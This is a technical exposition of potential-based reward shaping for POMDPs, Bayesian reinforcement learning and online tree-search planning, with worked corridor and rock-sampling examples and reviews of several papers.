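In cell 3 of the corridor, the potential is 1 if the bottom exit gives the reward and 0.81 if the top exit does. Its expected value is 0.81 + 0.19b, where b is the agent's probability that the bottom exit gives the reward. At b = 0.5 this is 0.905, the same amount by which the privileged potential lowered the agent's values. The agent can compute the expected potential from its own belief, so the shaping reward can't reveal the hidden state.

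However, an expected potential doesn't reward the agent for gathering information. Reading the noisy sign changes b from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and a potential that is linear in b has the same average over those two beliefs as it has at 0.5. This holds for every observation, because the possible updated beliefs always average to the agent's prior belief.

A potential can instead measure certainty, for example with negative entropy:

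φ(b) = log |S| + Σ_s b(s) log b(s)

Here |S| is the number of hidden states, and the constant makes the potential zero when all states are equally likely. The noisy sign raises this potential whichever way it points. However, the potential rewards all information equally, including facts that don't affect what the agent should do.

The remaining kind of potential expresses a preference order, in which the designer assigns higher values to the beliefs the agent should reach first. These need not be the most certain beliefs or the ones closest to the goal. Eck and colleagues tested potentials with short planning horizons, including one that favours a rock-sampling rover becoming certain about the rocks before it leaves the site.

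### Convexity

The optimal value function V\* of a POMDP is a maximum of linear functions of the belief, so it is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment between any two of its points. Each linear function gives the expected return of a plan, which fixes the agent's action after every possible sequence of observations. If a plan has expected return α(s) from hidden state s, its expected return from belief b is Σ_s b(s)α(s), which is linear in b. The optimal value V\*(b) is the largest of these returns over all plans.

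In cell 2 of the corridor with a perfectly reliable sign, only two plans matter. Going straight down is worth 0.9b, where b is the probability that the bottom exit pays. Reading the sign first is worth 0.9 if the top exit pays and 0.729 if the bottom exit pays, or 0.9 − 0.171b on average. The optimal value falls from 0.9 at b = 0 to about 0.756 at b = 0.84, then rises to 0.9 at b = 1. The agent should read the sign unless it is more than 84% sure that the bottom exit pays.

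Many POMDP solvers use this shape by storing a set of vectors, one for each plan, and calculating the value of a belief b as the maximum of Σ_s α(s)b(s) over the vectors α in the set. An update at one belief adds a vector that may also improve the values of nearby beliefs, so the solver can cover a continuous space with a limited number of updates. In 2010, Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues extended the approach to tasks whose rewards depend on the belief, such as those where the aim is to reduce uncertainty, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*. They proved that the value function is convex in the belief if the reward is, so existing solvers need only limited changes.

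A convex potential does not always keep the shaped rewards convex, although Eck and colleagues cite this work for the claim that it does. The shaping reward subtracts φ(b), so an action that changes nothing and reveals nothing has a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)φ(b), which is concave when φ is convex. With the certainty potential from the noisy-sign example and γ = 0.9, this reward is −0.1 at b = 0 and b = 1 but 0 at b = 0.5, so the middle of the graph lies above the line between its ends. The shaped value function V\* − φ is a difference of two convex functions, and a set of vectors may be unable to represent it.

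Expected potentials avoid the problem because they are linear, and subtracting a linear function from a convex one leaves it convex. A designer who wants a certainty potential can leave the reward unchanged and start the solver's value estimates at φ. Exact value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation, gives the same sequence of policies either way, and the estimates stay convex without the shaping reward. Planners that search a tree of future beliefs, like those of Eck and colleagues, don't need convexity because they calculate values only for the beliefs in the tree.

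### Shaping a search for an odour source

*Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows* (Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues, 2022) uses an expected potential in a much larger problem. A moth or mosquito tracks an odour that turbulence has broken into patches, so it detects the odour only occasionally and can't simply follow the concentration upwards. In the model, the agent moves on a grid of 81 by 41 points. At each step it detects the odour with a probability that depends on its position relative to the source, then updates its belief about where the source is. The reward is 1 for finding the source and 0 otherwise.

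Their derivation follows the same steps as the proof for states, with beliefs in place of states. With the signs used here, the shaping reward, averaged over the possible observations, is

F(b,a) = γ Σ_o Pr(o | b,a) φ(b′) − φ(b)

They then restrict φ to expected potentials to suit their solver, Perseus, which stores vectors and updates them at a fixed sample of beliefs. The shaping reward then becomes an ordinary reward for states and actions, F(s,a) = γ Σ_s′ Pr(s′ | s,a) φ(s′) − φ(s), and the solver needs no changes.

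The potential was φ(s) = −g(D), where D is the number of moves to the source and g is an increasing function. Since g(0) = 0, the potential is zero at the source, as it should be where an episode ends. Heinonen and colleagues tried several forms of g, including 0.1D, 0.001D² and a logarithmic one. The expected distance to the source is a crude hint compared with the optimal value function. Because it is linear in the belief, it doesn't reward the agent for information on average, so the solver must learn when a sideways move in search of the odour is worth the time.

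Even so, a good choice of g greatly reduced the number of iterations the solver needed. On the full grid, the solver without shaping never matched the shaped one, however many iterations it ran. On smaller problems of around 100 points, shaping was unnecessary and sometimes counterproductive. Shaping therefore seems to help when the solver can't get close enough to the optimum on its own.

Shaping also made the solver less stable. Policy quality sometimes fluctuated sharply between iterations, especially with larger potentials and discount factors closer to 1. At the middle of three emission rates, g = 0.1D worked very well with γ = 0.98 but poorly with every other discount factor tested, so the paper recommends choosing γ first. Part of the reason may be that the potential is large relative to the task's return. Fifty moves from the source, 0.1D equals 5, while the task's own return never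 exceeds 1. The potentials cancel in an exact solution, but a small relative error in the shaped values can still hide the differences that matter for the task.

In the main tests, the policies found with shaping beat all the heuristics. At the middle emission rate, starting 45 grid points downwind, the chosen policy took an average of 39.1 more steps than the shortest path, compared with 43.8 for the best heuristic and 75.5 for infotaxis, which always makes the move with the highest expected information gain. Heinonen and colleagues had picked this policy partly because it beat the heuristics in earlier trials, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

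They also warn against bonuses that don't come from a potential, such as a reward for each detection. With a bonus of 0.1 and γ = 0.98, an agent that moved back and forth forever between two cells where it detects the odour half the time would expect a discounted return of 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, more than the reward of 1 for finding the source. A certainty potential would also reward informative detections, but the agent couldn't accumulate that reward without limit.

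### When the environment is unknown

Beliefs can also cover the environment. An agent that doesn't know its transition probabilities can treat them as a hidden state that never changes. In model-based Bayesian reinforcement learning, the agent starts with a prior distribution over possible environments and updates it with every transition it sees. The agent's current state and this belief together form the state of a larger MDP, the Bayes-adaptive MDP (BAMDP). The optimal policy for the BAMDP is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it explores exactly as much as is worthwhile on average over the environments in the prior. Finding this policy is intractable in general.

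*Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Lim et al., 2015) derives two potentials for this setting that need no prior knowledge of the particular task. The first is a weighted average of the current position's optimal values in ten environments sampled from the current belief, each solved as an ordinary MDP and weighted by its updated probability. The second comes from solving a single optimistic environment in which every action carries a bonus of β / (1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that position.

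Their planner builds a search tree and keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node. It uses the upper bounds to decide which branches to explore and the lower bounds to choose the action. Kim and colleagues prove that shaping has no effect if the planner subtracts the potential from both bounds at each new node, even though the true values shift the same way. The planner expands exactly the same nodes as it would without shaping.

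They therefore subtract the potential from the lower bound only, and subtract the smallest possible potential from the upper bound. In terms of the original task, this raises the upper bound of promising nodes, so the planner explores them earlier. For any given tree, the lower bounds still select the same action as without shaping, so the potential directly affects only where the planner searches.

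Kim and colleagues gave each planner 0.1 seconds per step. The table shows the average total reward in their two largest tasks, starting from a flat prior:

| Planner | 10 × 10 grid | Maze with 264 states |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier tree search with simple bounds | 9.0 | 139 |
| New search, no shaping | 21.4 | 772 |
| New search, sampled environments | 24.5 | 786 |
| New search, optimistic environment | 28.2 | 937 |

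Most of the improvement over the earlier search came from tighter bounds, but shaping clearly contributed too. The comparison somewhat favors the optimistic potential, because Kim and colleagues chose the best of six values of β. With a more structured prior, the gain from shaping was smaller on the grid (36.3 against 33.9) and too small to distinguish from chance on a five-state chain.

The guarantee also requires the potential to stay fixed for each pair of position and belief, even though the program sometimes samples new environments. Kim and colleagues proposed storing each value in a table for reuse, but left the table out of the experiments because the planner did well without it and rarely reached the same pair twice. The reported results therefore show that the hints were useful, but in a version that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

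### Potentials over a whole training run

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, apply the same idea to learning algorithms that keep no explicit belief. Their state consists of the current position and the history h of everything the agent has observed during training. A shaping reward has potential form if

F(h_t) = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

for some function φ of the history. Ordinary state potentials are a special case, and φ can also measure what the agent has learned.

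The optimal value of a situation is the sum of the value of opportunity, which is what the situation would be worth given only the agent's initial knowledge, and the value of information, which is the increase due to what the agent has since learned. For example, suppose a caterpillar can eat from a weed for a reward of 21 per step or take a penalty of 5 to visit a bush, which has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. With γ = 0.95, staying at the weed is worth 420, while visiting the bush and coming back if it is empty is worth 600. An algorithm that assumes it will never revise its policy values the weed at 420 and the bush at 280, so it never explores. A bonus for information can correct this error.

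Lidayan and colleagues' main theorem extends the 1999 result to learning algorithms. If the shaping reward has potential form, an algorithm that is Bayes-optimal with it is Bayes-optimal without it, and no other form guarantees this in every BAMDP. The sufficiency proof uses the familiar cancelling sum and assumes that the history excludes the shaping rewards, so that the algorithm can't treat them as evidence about the environment. They also bound the loss from looking only k steps ahead with the shaping reward. If potentials and rewards have maximum magnitudes Φ and R, the loss is at most 2γ^k (Φ + Rγ/(1−γ)), or about 0.14 for γ = 0.9, k = 50, Φ = 5 and R = 1.

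Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem in meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains a recurrent network to learn well. Each network had ten pulls on two slot machine arms, one paying with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, without knowing which was which. Early in training, the networks switched arms too often. The potential was the number of times the network had pulled whichever arm paid out first, and it was set to zero after the last pull. With this shaping, the networks learned to stick with a good arm sooner and still converged to the optimal strategy. When the researchers used the same count directly as a bonus, the networks kept pulling the first arm that paid, even when it was the bad one.

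### Why the potential must be bounded and increasing

Most designers care more about the final policy than about the algorithm that learns it. The policy usually runs in episodes, and the learner tries to maximise the return of each one. A potential over the training history carries over between episodes, which leaves an extra term in each episode's return. Setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode would remove this term, but Lidayan and colleagues consider that inappropriate for information, which keeps its value after the episode ends.

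The leftover term can mislead the learner if the potential can go down again. Suppose the potential is 1 while the agent watches a television that shows random images and 0 otherwise, and episodes last ten steps with γ = 0.9. A policy that finishes at the television gains 0.9^10, or about 0.35, in every episode. The next episode starts with a deduction of 1, but the deduction is the same for every policy, so the learner has no reason to avoid causing it. A potential that only rises can cause the same problem if it has no upper limit. For example, if it counts the different images the agent has seen and the television never repeats an image, watching raises it in every episode.

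Lidayan and colleagues prove that a potential that is bounded and never decreases avoids both problems. If it rises from 0 to at most 1 over training, it can rise by 0.01 or more in at most 100 episodes. After the last of these, shaping adds at most 0.01 to the return of the learner's policy, so if that policy maximises the shaped return, its return on the original task is within 0.01 of the optimum. The theorem doesn't specify when the last such episode will occur. An untried policy may still raise the potential by a large amount, but the learner can be rewarded for that increase only once.

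The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the program has to add the shaping rewards for the missing steps at the end, calculated as if the history had stayed unchanged.

In a simple test, an agent faced 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10. The potential was the number of different levers it had tried. With this shaping, the agent tried more levers than it did without shaping, then settled on the right one. When it was instead given a bonus for varied recent choices, it alternated between the right lever and others indefinitely.

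Mountain Car, a standard test problem, offers a more interesting comparison. A car in a valley is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so it has to build momentum by first backing up the opposite slope. Each step gives −1 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues compared three uses of the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- As a direct bonus, the distance led the car to climb further early in training but eventually to avoid the goal, so that it could keep collecting the bonus.
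- As an ordinary state potential, it preserved the optimal policy but didn't speed up learning. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the car lost its shaping reward each time it rolled back.
- The largest distance so far in training, smoothed over time, never falls and can't exceed the width of the valley. With this as the potential, the car learned to reach the goal sooner than without shaping.

The smoothed maximum rewards the car for discovering how to climb higher and doesn't penalise it for rolling back, which the task requires. The result comes from ten runs in one small environment, so it illustrates the design principle but doesn't show how often such potentials help.

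Lidayan and colleagues also modified a curiosity bonus that rewards an agent for transitions it predicts badly. In a row of eight states with a random television near the start and the reward at the far end, the original bonus led the agent to watch television and collect almost no reward. They replaced it with the sum of two potentials, one based on how unfamiliar each state is and a bounded one that increases with the agent's best prediction accuracy so far. The agent then found the reward faster than it did without any bonus. However, they set the unfamiliarity values by hand, as 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the rest. These values increase towards the reward, so some of the gain may come from guiding the agent to the goal.

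### When the belief is wrong

A belief is exact only if the agent has the right prior and model of its environment and applies Bayes' rule without error. Otherwise, the real probability of the next observation can depend on parts of the history that the computed belief leaves out. In that case, the belief is not a Markov state, and the Bellman equation based on it doesn't describe the agent's actual environment.

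The result about returns still holds when the agent's belief is wrong, because the belief is still a function of the history. Suppose the agent in the corridor trusts the sign completely, but the sign is random. Following it from cell 2 has a true return of about 0.407, compared with 0.45 for going straight down. A certainty potential gives the agent 0.9 for reading the sign, although it has learned nothing. If the potential is zero at the exits, the agent loses all of this by the end of the episode. Shaping therefore leaves the true returns of both policies unchanged, and a learner that relies on those returns can still discover that the sign is useless. But a planner that relies on its incorrect model predicts a return of 0.8145 for following the sign, with or without shaping, and keeps following it.

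Heinonen and colleagues tested how the policy that needed 39.1 extra steps performed when its model was wrong. In air with twice the turbulent diffusion and half the wind speed that the agent assumed, it needed 349.1 extra steps, compared with 174.5 for infotaxis. Its rate of failing to find the source within 10,000 steps rose from 0.005% to 2.6%. In air less turbulent than assumed, it needed 91.2 extra steps and came second among the five methods. The researchers didn't compare policies trained with and without shaping in these conditions, so the results show the danger of optimising for the wrong model but don't isolate any effect of the potential.

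A wrong prior has similar consequences. Kim and colleagues tested their planner on two slot machine arms with success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, using priors that reversed them. In two of three cases, the planner matched the Bayes-optimal policy. A competing planner, with an exploration setting tuned to the problem, did better than both. This is possible because a Bayes-optimal policy is best on average over its prior, and the real environment was very unlikely under that prior.

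The result about returns can also fail if the program changes its model during an episode. Suppose the noisy sign has raised b to 0.8, and the agent has received credit for a certainty of 0.278. The program then lowers its estimate of the sign's accuracy from 80% to 60%, which changes b to 0.6 and the certainty to 0.029. If the program subtracts the new value when the agent leaves, the agent keeps most of a reward it should have lost. The same error occurs if the program approximates the belief with random samples and draws new ones between the two calculations of the potential. The program can prevent this error by storing the potential it computed on arrival and subtracting that number at the next step.

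## Planning to a fixed depth in a POMDP

The leftover term γ^T φ(end) can bias an agent that learns from training episodes towards the wrong policy, but it can help a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. The potential of the last situation considered replaces the later rewards that the planner does not calculate. This helps only if it changes the action the planner would otherwise have chosen.

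### How online planning works

A POMDP solver can work offline, computing a policy before the agent starts for all the beliefs it might hold, or online, planning only from the agent's current belief. *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming* (2025) presents one of many recent online methods. It notes that solving infinite-horizon POMDPs is undecidable in the worst case, meaning that no algorithm can solve them all, and that most current approximate solvers plan online. Eck and Soh (2014), in *Online Heuristic Planning for Highly Uncertain Domains*, give another reason to plan online. An offline policy has to suit many situations at once, and it may leave a robot in danger when something unexpected happens.

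An online planner builds a tree with the current belief at the root. From each belief it draws a branch for every action, and from each action a branch for every observation that could follow. Bayes' rule gives the belief at the end of each branch. At depth H the planner stops and works back towards the root with the Bellman equation:

Q_h(b,a) = R(b,a) + γ Σ_o Pr(o | b,a) max Q_{h−1}(b′,a′)

Here h is the number of steps left, R(b,a) is the expected immediate reward, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. With no steps left, the value is zero. The agent takes the action with the largest Q_H at the root, receives a real observation, updates its belief and builds a new tree. It may act for thousands of steps without planning more than H steps ahead.

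H has to be small because the tree grows exponentially. With five actions and two possible observations after each, every level has ten times as many beliefs as the one before, so there are a thousand at depth three and ten million at depth seven. Eck and Soh describe planners that improve the tree for a fixed amount of time before each action.

Eck and colleagues explain that a planner with a short horizon undervalues plans whose rewards come late and overvalues plans that earn a large reward at once and little afterwards. It usually undervalues information gathering most, which rarely earns a reward by itself.

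### Shaping as leaf evaluation

The usual remedy is leaf evaluation, which adds a heuristic value at the last situation of each branch. Chess programs have long done this, and the idea goes back to a 1950 paper by Claude Shannon. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, proved that potential-based shaping has the same effect. Their Lemma 1 says that, for any trajectory of H steps,

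shaped return = original return + γ^H φ(s_H) − φ(s_0)

The proof uses the cancelling sum from the section on returns, stopped at step H. The first two terms on the right are the return with leaf evaluation, using φ as the heuristic. The third term depends only on the root, so it is the same for every plan the agent compares.

Sorg and colleagues state the lemma for states, but the intermediate potentials also cancel for beliefs. Shaping changes the value of an H-step plan by γ^H E[φ(b_H)] − φ(b_0), where the expectation is over observations. If a branch stops early, at depth d, its leaf term is γ^d φ(b_d) instead. A designer can therefore ignore the intermediate shaping rewards and compute the potential only at the leaves.

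Sorg and colleagues point out that the lemma, which is about returns, does not ensure that every approximate planner makes the same decisions with and without shaping. For example, a planner that gives untried actions a fixed score of zero might rank them differently relative to tried actions, whose scores all shift by the constant −φ(s_0). For the planners they study, the decisions are the same.

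Because shaping is leaf evaluation, a planner that already evaluates its leaves must not add shaping without adjusting the leaf values. If those values are estimates V of the original task's value, adding shaping rewards with potential φ makes each leaf count as V + φ. Subtracting φ from the leaf values converts them to the shaped task, so each leaf counts as V again and the shaping has no effect. Sorg and colleagues' lemma is therefore compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that subtracting the potential from both bounds leaves the search unchanged.

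The ideal leaf value is V\*, the optimal value function of the original task. With V\* at the leaves, a planner that computes all its expectations exactly chooses an optimal action at any depth, even depth one. Sorg and colleagues conclude that no other change to the reward could improve such a planner.

General rewards are more flexible than potentials over states. If two trajectories of equal length have the same first and last states, a state potential adjusts both returns by the same amount, while an arbitrary reward can favour the one that passes through a particular state in the middle. This flexibility doesn't help a planner whose only error is its short horizon, but Sorg and colleagues found that it can help planners that also estimate values from samples. A history potential can also distinguish the two trajectories, because their histories differ even though they end in the same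 state.

### A rock of unknown quality

An agent stands beside a rock that is equally likely to be good or bad. It has three actions:

- Exit, for a reward of 10, which ends the episode.
- Check the rock, which costs nothing and reveals its quality with certainty.
- Sample the rock, for a reward of 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. A sampled rock is bad from then on.

The discount factor is 0.95. If the agent knows the rock is good, it should sample and then exit, which is worth 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5. If it knows the rock is bad, or has already sampled it, it should exit, which is worth 10. If it doesn't know, checking is equally likely to show that the rock is good or bad, so checking is worth 0.95 × (19.5 + 10) / 2 = 14.01. Exiting without checking is worth 10, and sampling without checking is worth −5 + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5.

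A planner with depth one compares only immediate rewards, which are 10 for exiting, 0 for checking and −5 for sampling, so it exits and gives up about 4 in expected return. Planning two steps ahead doesn't help, because the best two-step plan that begins with a check is worth only 9.5. The planner needs a depth of at least three to consider checking, sampling a good rock and then exiting.

The table lists a depth-one planner's scores for exit, check and sample, in that order, under different potentials. The scores omit −φ(root), which is the same for all three actions. The potential after an exit is always zero.

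| Potential | Quality unknown | Known good | Known bad or sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 0, −5 | 10, 0, 10 | 10, 0, −20 |
| 8 if certain | 10, 7.6, 2.6 | 10, 7.6, 17.6 | 10, 7.6, −12.4 |
| 12 if certain | 10, 11.4, 6.4 | 10, 11.4, 21.4 | 10, 11.4, −8.6 |
| Optimal value | 10, 14.01, 4.5 | 10, 18.53, 19.5 | 10, 9.5, −10.5 |

Rewarding certainty seems a natural way to make the agent check. But suppose the potential is c whenever the agent is certain of the rock's quality and 0 otherwise. Checking an unknown rock then scores 0.95c, so the agent checks only if 0.95c is more than 10. Once it knows that the rock is bad, a further check also scores 0.95c, because the agent is still certain afterwards. A potential large enough to make the agent check is therefore large enough to keep it from ever leaving. (If 0.95c is exactly 10, the two actions tie in both situations, and any fixed preference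 between them fails in one of the two.)

Giving the exit the potential c as well doesn't solve the problem. Exiting then scores 10 + 0.95c, which is always 10 more than checking, so the agent never checks.

With the optimal value as the potential, the planner chooses correctly in every column, checking the unknown rock, sampling the good one and leaving the bad one. This potential is 19.5 when the rock is known to be good and 10 when it is known to be bad. A certainty potential must be the same in both cases, although only the good rock offers anything beyond the exit reward.

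The potential doesn't have to be exact. The agent checks only if the potentials for a good and a bad rock add up to more than 20 / 0.95, or about 21.05. It leaves a bad rock only if the potential there is less than 10.53. If the designer correctly sets the bad rock's potential to 10, any potential between about 11.1 and 20.5 for the good rock produces the right action in all three situations.

An expected potential has a different weakness here, in that it doesn't reward information. Suppose the designer uses the values 19.5 and 10 as the potentials of a good and a bad rock, so the unknown rock has a potential of 14.75. Suppose also that the agent has a fourth action, waiting, which does nothing. Checking and waiting then both score 0.95 × 14.75 = 14.01, and an agent that breaks the tie in favor of waiting will wait forever. A depth-two planner correctly prefers to check at once, because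 waiting delays the check by a step and so scores only 13.31.

### Infinite-horizon guarantees and finite-horizon gains

The agent that never leaves is also acting suboptimally in the shaped task, so it is not a counterexample to the 1999 theorem. Suppose c = 12 and the agent knows the rock is bad. Including the root's potential, exiting gives a shaped reward of 10 − 12 = −2, while another check gives 0.95 × 12 − 12 = −0.6. The planner compares only these two values, so it checks. But checking forever gives −0.6 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.6 / (1 − 0.95) = −12. Exiting is therefore better by 10, as in the original task, and the planner misses this because it doesn't search deep enough to count the later losses.

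Eck and colleagues (2013) claim that, over an infinite horizon, shaping keeps its familiar guarantee that optimising the shaped reward also optimises the original one. They also claim that, with a fixed short horizon, shaping can lead to policies that earn more of the original reward. They state that proofs are possible along the lines of those for reinforcement learning, but leave publishing them for later.

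*Active Sensing in Complex Multiagent Environments*, Eck's summary of his doctoral research, also makes both claims. Eck wanted to combine rewards for improving the agent's knowledge with the ordinary costs of sensing, without changing what the agent was ultimately supposed to achieve. Shaping appealed to him because it keeps the guarantees from reinforcement learning and steers short-horizon planning towards rewards beyond the horizon.

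Both claims can be true, but not of the same optimisation problem. If shaping preserved the ranking of all H-step plans, the planner would choose the same action with or without it, so shaping could not help. Setting the potential to zero at every leaf would preserve the ranking. That rule is correct at the end of a training episode, but it would make the potential useless for planning, as it does for the exploration algorithm R-max. The potential should be zero where the task has really ended, as it has after the exit, but keep its value where the planner merely stopped searching.

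Canonaco and colleagues call the effect of a finite horizon on shaping a bias, which is accurate when the agent is learning to maximise the H-step return. An online planner's H-step return, however, is itself a biased estimate of the agent's actual objective, and a good potential corrects that bias. Canonaco and colleagues' bound on the horizon, 48 steps in the earlier example with γ = 0.9, is also far deeper than a planner can search exhaustively.

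A deeper search reduces the harm a bad potential can do, because the leaf term is multiplied by γ^H. With c = 12, the agent beside the bad rock keeps checking as long as 0.95^H × 12 is more than 10, so it leaves once the planner looks four steps ahead. With c = 100, the planner would need to look 45 steps ahead.

The certainty potential becomes useful at depth two. The lookahead now includes the reward for sampling a good rock, so the certainty bonus only has to make up for the later exit reward, which is still beyond the horizon. For moderate values of c, checking the unknown rock scores 9.5 + 0.451c, which exceeds 10 if c is above about 1.11. The agent still leaves the bad rock as long as c is below about 11.08. Almost any reasonable value of c therefore works at depth two, where the planner without shaping still fails, whereas no value worked at depth one. A potential that does badly with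 one horizon may be a good choice with a slightly longer one.

### How much accuracy buys

There is a simple bound on the loss from an imperfect potential. Suppose φ differs from V\* by at most ε at any leaf, and is exact after an exit. Working back through H levels multiplies the error by γ^H, so the planner's estimate of each action is wrong by at most γ^H ε. In the worst case it overestimates a poor action by this amount and underestimates the best one by the same amount, which makes its choice worse by up to 2γ^H ε. The agent can make such a mistake at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most

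2γ^H ε / (1 − γ)

The bound is usually pessimistic. With γ = 0.95, ε = 1 and H = 1, it allows a loss of 38, although the agent in the rock example can never earn more than 19.5. It still shows why a deeper search and a better potential both help, and why they can substitute for each other. Planning without shaping is the case φ = 0, where ε is the largest absolute value of V\*.

A more accurate potential doesn't always give better behaviour. Suppose a designer sets the certainty potential to 14.75, the average of 19.5 and 10. At every belief, this potential is at least as close to the optimal value as zero is, and it gives the check the correct score of 14.01. But the agent never exits. Half the time it earns 10 from a good rock, one step late, so its expected return is 4.75. The planner without shaping exits at once and earns 10.

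A safer potential is the value of a policy that the agent could follow. By the standard policy improvement argument, an exact planner that uses this potential at its leaves does at least as well as that policy from every belief, at any depth. Suppose the policy samples a rock known to be good and exits otherwise. Its value is 19.5 when the rock is known to be good and 10 in the other two situations. The policy never checks the rock, but a depth-one planner that uses the policy's value as its potential does, and so behaves optimally.

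The planners that Eck and Soh describe use a similar idea. Like Kim and colleagues' planner, they keep upper and lower bounds on values and choose actions using the lower bounds. They initialise both bounds from simple policies computed in advance. The certainty potential is not based on such a policy, and no policy has a value of 14.75 from a rock the agent knows to be bad.

### Experiments with RockSample

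The rock example is a small variant of RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover moves over a grid containing several rocks of unknown quality. Eck and colleagues used RockSample to test shaping in online planning. Their rover earned 10 for sampling a good rock, lost 10 for sampling a bad one, and earned 10 for leaving the grid. Its sensor was more accurate close to a rock.

At each step the rover built the complete plan tree up to a fixed depth. Eck and colleagues chose this design because other online planners, which search deeper by concentrating on likely or promising beliefs, may overlook valuable rewards elsewhere. With shaping, the planner can consider every belief within its horizon and still take some account of what lies beyond it.

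They compared planning without shaping with three potentials:

- **TopBelief** measures how certain the rover is, taking advantage of the fact that its belief about each rock is a separate part of the state.
- **ClosestDistance** depends on the distance to the nearest rock whose quality is still uncertain, so that the rover moves to where its sensor works well.
- **NoExit** gives priority to becoming certain about all the rocks before leaving the grid.

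The results count only the original reward, without the shaping terms. This is the right comparison because a planner can easily score well on a bonus that its designer doesn't care about. At the shortest horizons, planning with each of the three potentials earned more than planning without shaping. None of the potentials did significantly worse than no shaping at any horizon tested, and NoExit earned much more.

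The size of the gain from NoExit fits Eck and colleagues' explanation. With a short horizon, the rover without shaping left the grid for a guaranteed reward of 10 whenever it could, although it would have earned more by finding and sampling more good rocks. This is the same mistake as in the rock example, and NoExit targets it directly.

TopBelief helped even though a certainty potential fails completely at depth one beside a single rock. This is probably because a rover in the middle of the grid can't leave within a short horizon, so it often chooses between actions that all have an immediate reward of zero. Even a crude preference for information is then better than none. The rock example combines the two decisions in one place, where the level of the potential has to be right as well as its order.

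ClosestDistance may have done less well than NoExit because its potential can fall when the rover becomes certain about the nearest rock, since the nearest uncertain rock is then farther away. Over an infinite horizon, later gains cancel this drop, but a short-horizon planner may count only the drop. The potential rewards the rover for approaching a rock but doesn't necessarily reward it for becoming certain about that rock.

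NoExit also shows that a potential can depend heavily on the designer already knowing what goes wrong. A simplified version for the rock example assigns a potential of −12 to having exited while the rock's quality is unknown, and 0 to everything else. Exiting then scores 10 − 11.4 = −1.4 while the quality is unknown, so a depth-one planner checks the rock first, and it still exits for 10 if the rock is bad. But this potential is not zero at the end of the episode, so it changes the task. A large enough penalty would make the agent check even if checking lowered its expected return in the original task.

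The experiment is good evidence that a hint can improve a short-horizon planner on a problem where the main difficulty is that the planner heads for the exit too soon. It is weaker evidence that shaping is better than other ways of evaluating leaves, because the only comparison was with a planner that had no leaf values. By Lemma 1, the natural alternative to test would be a heuristic computed from a simple policy. Eck and colleagues cite Sorg and colleagues as showing that shaping is useful in fully observed planning, but the main finding of Sorg and colleagues is that less restricted rewards can do better.

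### Planning time and the order of the search

Eck's doctoral dissertation, *Reflective, Deliberative Agent-Based Information Gathering* (2015), presents shaping as a form of metareasoning, or reasoning by the agent about its own knowledge, for planning under time limits. The strongest practical argument for shaping is that it saves planning time. In the rock example, a depth-one planner with a good potential makes the right choice after considering four situations below the root, while a depth-three planner without shaping considers 31 to make the same choice.

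With unlimited time, the agent could search deeper and would need no potential. When time is short, a potential helps only if it can be computed quickly. A certainty measure needs one pass over the belief at each leaf, while a potential that requires solving another planning problem may take more time than it saves.

A planner that can't expand its whole tree also has to decide which leaves to expand first, and a heuristic for choosing them is different from a potential. AEMS2, a widely used search method, expands the leaf that contributes most to the uncertainty about the root's value. It scores each leaf by the gap between its upper and lower bounds, weighted by the discounted probability of the observations that lead there, and considers only leaves reached by choosing the action with the highest upper bound at each step.

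Eck and Soh argue that this works poorly when an agent needs many observations before it can act well. Early in planning, the gaps are large everywhere, so the heuristic can't distinguish between the leaves. They considered expanding the leaves with the most certain beliefs instead, but a search guided by certainty alone can get stuck in parts of the tree that don't lead towards large rewards. The agent that stays beside the bad rock because it is certain there has the same problem.

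Their heuristic scores a leaf by multiplying the certainty there, the upper bound on the leaf's value, its discounted likelihood and a term that grows slowly with its depth. The depth term favours the long sequences of observations that such tasks require. A second mechanism switches between this heuristic and the one based on error bounds, choosing whichever is improving faster and is expected to yield the higher reward. This lets the agent concentrate first on reducing uncertainty and later on collecting rewards. On complex, highly uncertain problems, the combination found successful policies more than ten times faster than earlier methods, and on simpler problems it performed about as well as they did.

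Even with a poor search heuristic, Eck and Soh's method is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal action in finite time, because the heuristic affects only the order in which the planner expands the tree. A potential at the leaves of a fixed-depth tree, however, affects the values themselves. For example, with a certainty potential of 14.75 and a depth of three, the agent beside the bad rock still prefers another check, no matter how the planner orders the search or how long it has to finish.

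## Planners that sample, and approximate beliefs

A planner can compute every expectation in its tree exactly only in small problems. Larger problems have too many possible observations to list, and the designer often has a simulator but not the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires. Practical planners therefore use random samples to estimate values and represent beliefs. Sampling causes errors throughout the tree, and a potential can't correct most of them. Sampling can also make the potential itself a noisy estimate.

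### Monte Carlo tree search

Most sampling planners for POMDPs descend from POMCP, which Silver and Veness published in 2010. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, describe how it works. Each simulation starts from a hidden state drawn at random from the current belief. At every history h already in the tree, the planner picks the action with the largest value of

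Q(h,a) + c √( log N(h) / N(h,a) )

Here Q is the average return so far, N counts visits, and the constant c determines how strongly the planner favours actions it has rarely tried. A simulator then supplies the next state, observation and reward. When the simulation reaches a history outside the tree, the planner adds it as a new node and estimates its value with a rollout, which continues the simulation under a simple, often random, policy. The planner then updates the averages at all the nodes the simulation passed through.

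The states that reach a node, called particles, approximate the belief there. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (2026) explains that POMCP therefore does not need to maintain an explicit belief.

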